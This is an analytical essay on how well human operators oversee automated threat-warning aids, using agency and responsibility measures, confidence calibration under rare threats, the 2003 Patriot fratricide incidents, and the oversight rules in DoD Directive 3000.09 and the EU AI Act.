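| What changed | Study | Result |
|---|---|---|
| More of the task automated | Berberian and colleagues | Ratings fell and binding weakened |
| More of the task automated | Chen and Zhang | Ratings fell |
| More support, with cadets still deciding | Salatino and colleagues | Ratings fell and binding did not change |
| More reliable system | Vantrepotte and colleagues | Binding weakened |
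| More reliable system | Chen and Zhang | Ratings rose |
| Morally hard trials | Salatino and colleagues | Binding weakened |
| Morally hard trials | *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* | Implicit agency rose |

The machines in these studies took over different parts of the action. *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?* describes a proposal that the sense of agency combines a sense of intending an action, of starting it and of controlling it. The autopilot took over all three in turn. The system that imposed a direction removed the choice but left the keypress to the participant, and the cadets' system left all three to the cadets. The sense of agency may therefore really have dropped in one task and stayed the same in another.

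The delays differed too. Berberian and colleagues found no reliable effect of automation at their shortest delay, 750 milliseconds. The cadets heard their tone after 200, 500 or 800 milliseconds, so binding may have been insensitive to support at those delays.

The autopilot results fit an effort account as well as they fit agency, because people who had to choose and dial in a heading worked harder before pressing the button than people who only pressed it. But the cadets took 4.6 seconds over the morally hard decisions, compared with 2.3 and 2.8 over the others, and showed less binding on them. If longer decisions take more effort, the effort account predicts more binding on the hard decisions.

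Cadets may differ from civilians in their sense of control. In *The effect of military training on the sense of agency*, civilians estimated a shorter interval between their action and its outcome when they chose freely than when someone ordered them to act. This shortening, called binding, is used as an indirect measure of the sense of control. Junior cadets gave long estimates in both cases. If military training weakens binding even in free choices, an automated aid has less of it left to reduce.

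The results also depend on which effect people are judging. A shot starts a chain of events, from the launch to the impact to what investigators find afterwards. In two experiments by Didion and colleagues, people gave a computer an instruction and the computer acted on it. Binding appeared for the computer's first action but not for the final outcome, though people still judged that they had caused the outcome when it was meaningful and their instruction had been specific. So a study that plays a tone at launch may find a strong sense of agency in operators who feel little connection to the impact.

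Direct ratings look like the better choice for a study of operators. Reliability aside, they fell with greater support or automation in every study here that reported them separately, whereas binding weakened, stayed the same or grew stronger depending on the task. Binding could usefully supplement direct ratings where operators have reason to misreport, but it cannot replace them.

### How much of the decision was the operator's?

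Douer and Meyer measure influence with a quantity from information theory. Entropy, written H, is the uncertainty about what will happen, in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and an event that is certain has an entropy of 0. For an operator who fires on a share f of contacts,

H = −f × log₂ f − (1 − f) × log₂ (1 − f).

The responsibility measure is the share of this uncertainty that remains once the aid's output is known:

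responsibility = H(action, given the aid's output) / H(action).

The result is 0 if the aid's output always determines the operator's action, and 1 if the operator acts independently of the aid. The paper's second form of the formula contains a misprint. It subtracts the entropy of the operator's action, instead of the entropy of the aid's output, from the joint entropy of the two.

The operator in the example fires 54 times after 75 alarms and 6 times after 125 silences.

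| | Contacts | Shots | Share fired on | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All contacts | 200 | 60 | 30% | 0.881 |
| After an alarm | 75 | 54 | 72% | 0.855 |
| After silence | 125 | 6 | 4.8% | 0.278 |

The average uncertainty about the operator's action once the aid's output is known is (75 × 0.855 + 125 × 0.278) / 200 = 0.494 bits, so the operator's responsibility is 0.494 / 0.881 = 0.56. This operator's action is almost fully predictable when the aid is silent, but after an alarm it is nearly as uncertain as it would be if the output were unknown.

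The measure also gives the share of responsibility an operator ought to have. For an operator with an unaided sensitivity of 1.5, the two-cutoff strategy that produces 179 correct decisions gives a responsibility of 0.48. The operator in the example therefore departs from the aid a little less predictably than an ideal operator would.

Operators can have a high responsibility value without judging well. Someone who overrode 21 alarms and 6 silences chosen at random would also have a responsibility of 0.56, but would get about 155 of the 200 decisions right instead of 174. Someone who always did the opposite of what the aid indicated would score 0, because the aid's output would predict all their actions.

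The measure also credits the aid with decisions it did not affect. An operator who never looks at the aid and identifies every contact correctly would fire on 45 of the 75 contacts that set off an alarm and 5 of the 125 that do not, which gives a responsibility of 0.64 instead of 1. The operator and the aid often agree because both are responding to real threats. Douer and Meyer describe the measure as the human's unique contribution, and 0.64 is fair in that sense, since the aid would have made many of the same decisions. But it does not show what the aid caused. To measure that, researchers need to record operators' answers before showing them the aid's output, or assign the advice at random, as Holbrook and colleagues did with their robot.

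### What people did and what they felt they did

Douer and Meyer compared the responsibility that would be best in theory, the responsibility people actually took, and how much people felt they had contributed. In the first experiment, 60 students sorted intact items from faulty ones by the length of a rectangle, and each worked with a weaker aid and a stronger one. In the second, 30 students worked with two equally sensitive aids, one of which had such a low cutoff that it flagged 80% of the items and was right about only half of those. The ratings in the last column run from 1 to 7 and combine three statements about how much the student relied on or needed the aid.

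| Student's sensitivity | Aid's sensitivity | Best in theory | Measured | Felt contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| 1.0 | 2.3 | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| 2.3 | 1.0 | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| 2.3 | 2.3 | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |
| 1.0 (second experiment) | 2.3 | 12% | 43% | 2.3 |
| 1.0 (second experiment) | 2.3, very low cutoff | 73% | 85% | 4.2 |

The students who could hardly tell the items apart should have left nearly everything to the good aid, but they took almost four times as much responsibility as was best. As a result, their combined sensitivity was 2.0, lower than the aid's own 2.3, so they would have done better by copying the aid.

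Students' ratings of their contribution correlated with measured responsibility at 0.94 across the six group averages. Douer and Meyer take this as evidence that people judged their contribution quite accurately. The correlation does show that the students could tell when they mattered and when they did not. But the ratings were not percentages, so they cannot show whether the students got the amount right, and group averages cannot show whether individual students knew if they contributed more than others. The students also learned after every item whether they had been right, which operators in service seldom do.

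Douer and Meyer add that the two measures in the second experiment became identical after normalisation. If they standardised each measure's two averages or rescaled them to run from 0 to 1, this was bound to happen, because either method makes any two pairs of numbers identical if both pairs are in the same order.

In a statistical analysis of both experiments, students' opinion of the aid explained more of their feeling of contributing than their measured responsibility did. An operator who thinks highly of an aid may therefore report little control even while overriding it often. This would also fit the cadets, who felt less responsible when they received recommendations even though their choices changed little.

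### Does overconfidence reveal an illusion of control?

An illusion of control is a belief that one influences an outcome more than one does. Didion and colleagues give the example of gamblers who bet more when they start the bet themselves than when someone else does, although the odds are the same. *Rethinking personhood and agency* notes that people can also make the opposite mistake and fail to feel in control when they play a central part in causing the result.

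Good results can make people feel more in control than they are. Vantrepotte and colleagues describe a pointing task by Wen and co-workers in which a computer carried out people's correct commands and ignored their wrong ones. These people had less control than those whose commands were all carried out, but they felt a stronger sense of agency. In a study by Ueda and co-workers, the sense of agency also rose as automation improved people's performance, and fell only when the level of automation passed 90%.

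An overconfident operator does not necessarily have an illusion of control, as two hypothetical operators show. Both fire after every alarm and hold fire when there is none, so both have a responsibility of 0.

| | Operator C | Operator D |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence after an alarm | 85% | 60% |
| Share correct after an alarm | 60% | 60% |
| "On how many of the 200 contacts did you decide against the aid?" | 0 | 40 |
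| True number | 0 | 0 |

Operator C is overconfident by 25 points because C trusts the alarms too much, but C knows that the aid made every decision. Operator D's confidence exactly matches D's actual accuracy, but D wrongly believes that he or she overruled the aid 40 times.

Other mistakes can make operators overconfident without any illusion of control. An operator who overestimates the base rate of threats will expect too many alarms to be right. One who looks at the same blurred image as the aid may count the same evidence twice. Inconsistent use of the rating scale can also add to the gap between confidence and accuracy.

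Overconfidence on overrides comes closer to supporting the inference, because overrides are where the operator changes the result. If the example operator's stated 85% were accurate, the 27 overrides would have produced a net gain of 27 × (2 × 0.85 − 1) ≈ 19 correct decisions instead of 9. The operator therefore overestimates the benefit of their overrides by about 10 decisions. Even so, they may have misjudged their skill at recognising contacts rather than their control, since they had full control over whether to override.

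Overriding too often does not prove an illusion either. Douer and Meyer attribute the weak students' behaviour to an inflated view of their own ability. But in the second experiment these students rated the good aid's ability to tell the items apart at 5.9 out of 7 and their own at 4.1, so they knew the aid was better. They may have underestimated how much better it was, or moved their cutoffs too little when it gave its answer, as people did in Bartlett and McCarley's experiments. Douer and Meyer also suggest that operators who correctly feel they have no influence may interfere more than necessary because they want to be involved.

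Three findings together would make an illusion of control the most likely explanation. First, operators overestimate how often they changed the result when asked a question with a countable answer, such as the one in the table. Second, on contacts of similar difficulty, they are more overconfident about their overrides than about their agreements with the aid. Third, their confidence rises when they have more control over something that cannot affect whether they are right.

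Researchers can test whether feeling in control inflates confidence by randomly varying who launches the weapon. The operator sees the contact and the aid's output and decides to fire. The operator then presses the launch key on half of these decisions, and the computer launches at once on the operator's order on the other half. The operator rates control and confidence before seeing any result. Since the contact, the evidence and the decision are the same in both cases, pressing the key gives no reason to feel surer that the contact was a threat. If both confidence and control ratings are higher when operators press the key, the feeling of control is probably inflating their confidence. If only the control ratings are higher, operators can feel more in charge without becoming more overconfident.

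Existing experiments are similar to this test but do not rule out other explanations. Participants in the study by Vantrepotte and colleagues were more confident in their own choices (5.87 out of 8) than in those the system imposed (5.41). The difference was clear with the least reliable system but almost disappeared with the most reliable one (5.97 against 5.80). People who sensibly doubted a poor system would also produce this pattern.

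Chen and Zhang had 55 students inflate balloons that earned more money with every pump but paid nothing if they burst. The students stopped after an average of 17.0 pumps when pumping by hand and 14.8 when the computer pumped for them, although the balloons were equally likely to burst at a given size. Like the gamblers, they took more risk when they did the work themselves. But the computer added a pump every 0.3 seconds until they stopped it, so they may have stopped early to avoid overshooting. Chen and Zhang also did not ask how likely the students thought each balloon was to burst, so the result cannot show whether pumping by hand made them overconfident.

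## Using the ratings to judge oversight of a real warning system

In the 200-contact example, a quarter of the contacts are threats, and in several of the experiments half were. An operator of a real warning system may see thousands of harmless contacts for every threat, and seldom learns what most contacts were. A commander who wants to know whether that operator can catch the aid's errors must therefore score the ratings differently.

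### When one contact in a thousand is a threat

Suppose an aid is much better than the one in the example. It still alarms for 90% of the threats, but for only 1% of the non-threats instead of 20%. If one contact in 1,000 is a threat, 100,000 contacts would give these results:

| | Threats | Non-threats | All contacts | Aid right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aid alarms | 90 | 999 | 1,089 | 8.3% |
| Aid stays silent | 10 | 98,901 | 98,911 | 99.99% |
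| All contacts | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 | 98.99% |

About 8% of the alarms are real. An operator who always held fire would be right 99.9% of the time, more often than one who followed the aid, but would miss all 100 threats.

Overall calibration is almost uninformative here. If an operator fires at every alarm and states 99% confidence after every decision, average confidence matches the overall share correct to within a hundredth of a percentage point. But the operator is right only 8% of the time after an alarm, so confidence in those shots is 91 points too high. The overall average hides this overconfidence because the shots make up only about 1% of decisions.

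Whether to fire on an honest rating of 8% depends on how bad each error is and what other evidence the operator has. With no other evidence, firing at an alarm makes sense only if a miss is more than 11 times as bad as a wrongful shot. If the two errors are equally bad, the operator needs evidence of their own that is at least 11 times as likely from a threat as from a non-threat. Operators learn these odds slowly from experience, since 20 alarms in a row would all be false about 18% of the time.

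Real ratios can be more extreme. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, reviewed the Patriot air-defence system after the 2003 invasion of Iraq. It counted nine engagements of enemy ballistic missiles and some 41,000 coalition flights in 30 days. If each flight were one contact, only about 2% of this aid's alarms would be real. But each flight could pass many of the 60 Patriot units, and the Board estimated that there were millions of possible observations of friendly aircraft.

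Cazares suggests adding a second check. In her cargo example, a better screener examines only the 590 items that set off the first one. It catches 88 of the 90 dangerous items and raises a false alarm for 25 of the 500 harmless ones, which increases the share of alarms that are right from 15% to 78%. An operator who checks an aid's alarms plays the same role as the second screener. An operator as accurate as that screener would cut the 1,089 alarms to 88 real ones and about 50 false ones, so 64% would be real. That result depends on the second check having information that the first lacked.

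### What the Patriot crews could check

The Patriot tracks objects by radar, classifies them and shows them to its crew as symbols. In semi-automatic mode an operator must authorise each launch, and in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot units shot down two allied aircraft, killing three people.

The first was a British Tornado jet, descending towards its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) reports the British inquiry's finding that the Patriot classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile (a weapon that homes in on radar) flying straight at the battery. The Patriot's criteria for such missiles covered the many types available worldwide. The inquiry thought they should have been much tighter and based on what Iraq was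 known to have. The crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire.

The Patriot crew could check whether the contact answered a coded "friend or foe" signal. It did not, most likely because the jet's equipment had lost power without warning the aircrew. The battery had not loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted signal that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the Patriot crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery and had little idea what else was in the air. They could also have waited, as the inquiry found that the Patriot would probably have reclassified the jet as its flight path changed.

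The jet's failure to reply was weaker evidence than it seemed, because the Patriot had already used it to classify the jet. An operator who checked for a reply, found none and became more confident would have counted the same evidence twice.

The second aircraft, a US Navy F/A-18, was shot down on 2 April. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes the incident. Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, led the Army's own work on operator vigilance after the shootdowns. By the time of the incident, commanders had told units to keep their launchers on standby, apparently to allow a second look before firing. Radar interference then produced a false ballistic missile track. The officer directing the batteries ordered them to bring their launchers to ready, intending only that they prepare. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the order triggered a launch. The interceptor's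 seeker searched for the missile and detected the jet instead.

Ricks (2004), in *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet*, gives a simpler account of the military's finding, in which operators at two batteries and a command centre mistook the jet for a missile. If Hawley is right, nobody decided to fire in the ordinary sense, and a question that began "You fired on this contact" would have puzzled everyone involved. Anyone who plans to collect ratings from a real system must first find out which action commits the weapon and who takes it.

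The British inquiry found that the US Army trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and did not focus on teaching them to identify false alarms. The Defense Science Board also found that operators had learned to trust the software. It thought largely automatic operation would suit heavy missile attacks but did not suit Iraq well, and it recommended more operator involvement and control. Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, add that the Army knew before the war that the Patriot's classifications were not fully reliable, and treated this as a software fault to be fixed instead of explaining it to the operators.

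Others put less weight on trust. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command concluded the Tornado's attackers had fired in perceived self-defence and within their rules of engagement. Ding (2024) traces the computer malfunction to a disconnect between the Army's users and the contractors who wrote the software. In that case, only the developers could have fixed the problem, though a test of operators might have exposed it.

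No confidence ratings exist for either shootdown. The crew that shot down the Tornado may have been 95% sure that they faced a missile, or only 30% sure but unwilling to take the risk, since a missile would have killed them. Either belief is consistent with the inquiries' findings. The Army trained crews to trust the system, but that is only indirect evidence of what these operators expected of it.

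The record of shots cannot substitute for the ratings because it is too small to measure the system's accuracy, let alone one operator's. By Hawley's count, Patriots made 11 engagements in the war, two of them against friendly aircraft. That makes 82% of the engagements correct, with a 95% interval from roughly 52% to 95%.

An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer in the F/A-18 case because he had not stopped the interceptor in flight. Hawley considers the recommendation an obvious example of hindsight bias. A rating logged before the result was known would have shown what the officer believed at the time. But operators who expect a board to read their ratings may choose numbers that protect them, so an authority should decide in advance who can see the ratings and for what purpose.

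### A false nuclear warning

Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future*, think well-used automation could buy time, but they warn that users of automated nuclear early warning could surrender their judgement to the system in a crisis. An undergraduate thesis tested a version of this worry in an experiment that Tao summarises in *AI-nuclear integration*. In it, 113 people worked through five imagined crises between the United States and North Korea. They had 1 minute 45 seconds for each crisis to read 25 warning indicators, estimate the likelihood of a North Korean launch from 0% to 100%, and decide whether to strike first.

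Two of the three groups also saw a risk assessment that supposedly came from an AI. After each of the first four crises, participants learned whether North Korea had launched. One group's aid gave sensible assessments in all four crises, while the other's failed once by rating a low-risk situation as highly dangerous. In the fifth crisis, the indicators again looked fairly harmless, but the aid put the chance of an attack at 67% and recommended a strike.

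| Group | Launched a nuclear strike in the fifth crisis |
|---|---|
| Aid had been reliable | 31.4% |
| Aid had failed once | 9.1% |
| No aid | 8.8% |

These percentages are consistent with counts of 11 out of 35 people, 4 out of 44 and 3 out of 34. The difference between the top and bottom rows is 23 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about 5 to 41. An effect probably exists, but its size is very uncertain. Most participants (68%) reported no significant relevant expertise, and answering a survey is very different from working in a command post. Tao also points out that no group received the same advice from a human, so people may follow any adviser that has been right, whether human or machine.

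There was good reason to discount the aid's advice. The aid used only the same 25 indicators the participants had, so its assessment added no independent evidence. Four good assessments are also weak evidence that an aid is reliable, because one that was right half the time would get four in a row right one time in 16.

Tao recommends showing operators such failures in training. That may be sensible, but the fifth crisis tested participants only on a doubtful alarm, so those who had learned to ignore every alarm would have looked as well trained as those who had learned to check them. A fairer test would add a crisis in which the aid is right and the indicators are hard to read.

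Participants used percentages to rate the threat, not their own decisions. A researcher could convert these ratings into stated confidence, but with only one imagined crisis, there is no proportion of correct decisions to compare that confidence with. The experiment measures reliance on the aid but does not estimate overconfidence.

### A test with known contacts

To score ratings from a system in service, testers have to insert contacts whose identity they know. The order of the steps matters because testers cannot correct early mistakes during the analysis.

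1. Choose contacts that resemble those in service, as Cazares advises for any test of a detection system. Among the test alarms, keep the proportion of real threats close to the proportion expected in service. Add some threats that the aid misses.
2. Make sure that no test contact can cause a launch or a report up the chain of command. A false track on a live system with ready launchers is how the F/A-18's pilot died. A console that replays recorded data, with no connection to the weapon, is the safest place for the test.
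3. Use the crews, rules and displays of the real system, and spread the contacts over ordinary watches.
4. For each test contact, log the aid's output, what else the operator could see, the decision (including a decision made by doing nothing), the time taken and the stated confidence. Collect the rating before revealing what the contact was.
5. Score shots, holds and overrides separately for each operator, and report an interval with every figure.
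6. Repeat the test whenever the aid, the rules or the likely mix of contacts changes.

Spreading the contacts out makes the test slow, but it is necessary to reproduce the conditions of the real job. A general who asked Hawley's laboratory for help after the shootdowns described that job as almost 24 hours of boredom followed by one minute of panic. An hour of constant alarms at a training centre would measure a different skill. It could also miss the effects of fatigue on the ratings, since the tired sonar operators studied by Smith and colleagues kept finding targets while their ratings became less informative.

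It also matters to test real crews. West Point cadets changed their answers about half as often as the public did, so results from civilians may not transfer. Crews that work under different rules may also differ from each other. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) compares the Patriot with AEGIS, a US Navy system with much the same automatic functions. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default for the Patriot, while the Navy had several qualified sailors work on identifying each contact.

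Operators should not have to rate their chance of being right while they are making an urgent decision. According to Bode and Watts, an Iranian crew that shot down a Ukrainian airliner in 2020 had about ten seconds to interpret the radar data. The console can prompt for the rating immediately after the decision, as long as the operator has not yet seen the result.

Suppose an operator reviews 240 test alarms, 20 of them real, which is about the proportion in the rare-threat case. In service, this operator would have to watch roughly 22,000 contacts to see that many alarms.

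| Decision after an alarm | Decisions | Right | Share correct | Stated confidence | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fire | 36 | 16 | 44% | 80% | +36 points |
| Hold fire (override) | 204 | 200 | 98% | 95% | −3 points |
| All decisions | 240 | 216 | 90% | 93% | +3 points |

The operator was clearly overconfident when firing, since the 95% interval for the accuracy of those shots runs from about 28% to 61%. Across all 240 alarms, confidence and accuracy differ by only 3 points. Someone who never fired would have been right on 92% of the alarms, slightly more often than the operator, but the operator found 16 of the 20 threats. The commander has to judge whether finding them justifies 20 wrongful shots, because confidence ratings don't measure that.

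Testers should separately count how many of the threats missed by the aid the operator caught. The operator's ratings on these contacts cannot measure calibration, because the testers chose them for being threats. Testers can add harmless contacts on which the aid stays silent for balance, but no practical test can confirm accuracy as high as 99.99%. Even 300 correct holds in a row would show only that the error rate is below about 1%.

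Repeating the test matters because a small change can make old habits wrong. If an update cut the aid's false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.1%, the share of alarms that were real would rise from 8% to 47%. If war broke out and one contact in 100 were a threat, the share would rise to 48% with no change to the software. In either case, an operator who had rightly learned to doubt alarms would dismiss many real ones with too much confidence. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita also advise organisations to review their policies as the technology changes.

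### Signs of trouble

Some patterns in the results should prompt a closer look:

- An operator gives nearly the same rating after every alarm, so the ratings offer no help in deciding which shots to review.
- Ratings after alarms stay near the aid's overall accuracy (99% in the rare-threat case) when only 8% of alarms are real. The operator may have learned the wrong figure.
- The operator almost never overrides the aid. Measured responsibility is then close to zero, and the operator adds little however well calibrated the ratings are.
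- Overrides come with high confidence, but fewer than half of them are right.
- Confidence rises after a check that repeats evidence the aid has already used, as the missing friend-or-foe reply did.
- Ratings do not move after an update or a change in the threat.
- Operators do well on announced tests and worse on unannounced ones.
- Launches appear in the log with no decision or rating beside them. Either the system fired by itself or nobody knew that they had authorised it.

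None of these proves that an operator is at fault. Operators who never override may have no information of their own, in which case they need a better display or data link. After 2003 the Army added more oversight of engagement decisions and began teaching Patriot trainees how to query the system's classifications. Hawley notes that the training did not get much longer.

### What the directive and the AI Act require

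Hawley writes that, for about 20 years, the US military's automated air-defence systems had to remain under "positive human control", a requirement that was never clearly defined. In his experience, officials considered it met if somebody was sitting at the control station.

The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapons, in the version issued in January 2023, requires designs that allow commanders and operators to exercise appropriate levels of human judgement over the use of force. It also requires realistic testing, adequate training and controls that trained operators can readily understand. It sets no standard for how often an operator should catch the aid's errors and does not require confidence ratings. A test with known contacts could be part of the required testing, but a weapon could pass without one.

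Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires providers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, interpret its output correctly, disregard or override that output, and stop the system. Confidence ratings could help show whether overseers can do some of these things, but the article does not require them or set any other measure of success.

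The Act would not apply to most systems of the kind described here, because Article 2 excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A company that sold the same classifier for a civilian use that the Act treats as high-risk would have to meet Article 14 for that use. A defence ministry that wants this evidence for the weapon has to require it in the contract, for example by making results on test alarms a condition of accepting the aid and each later update.
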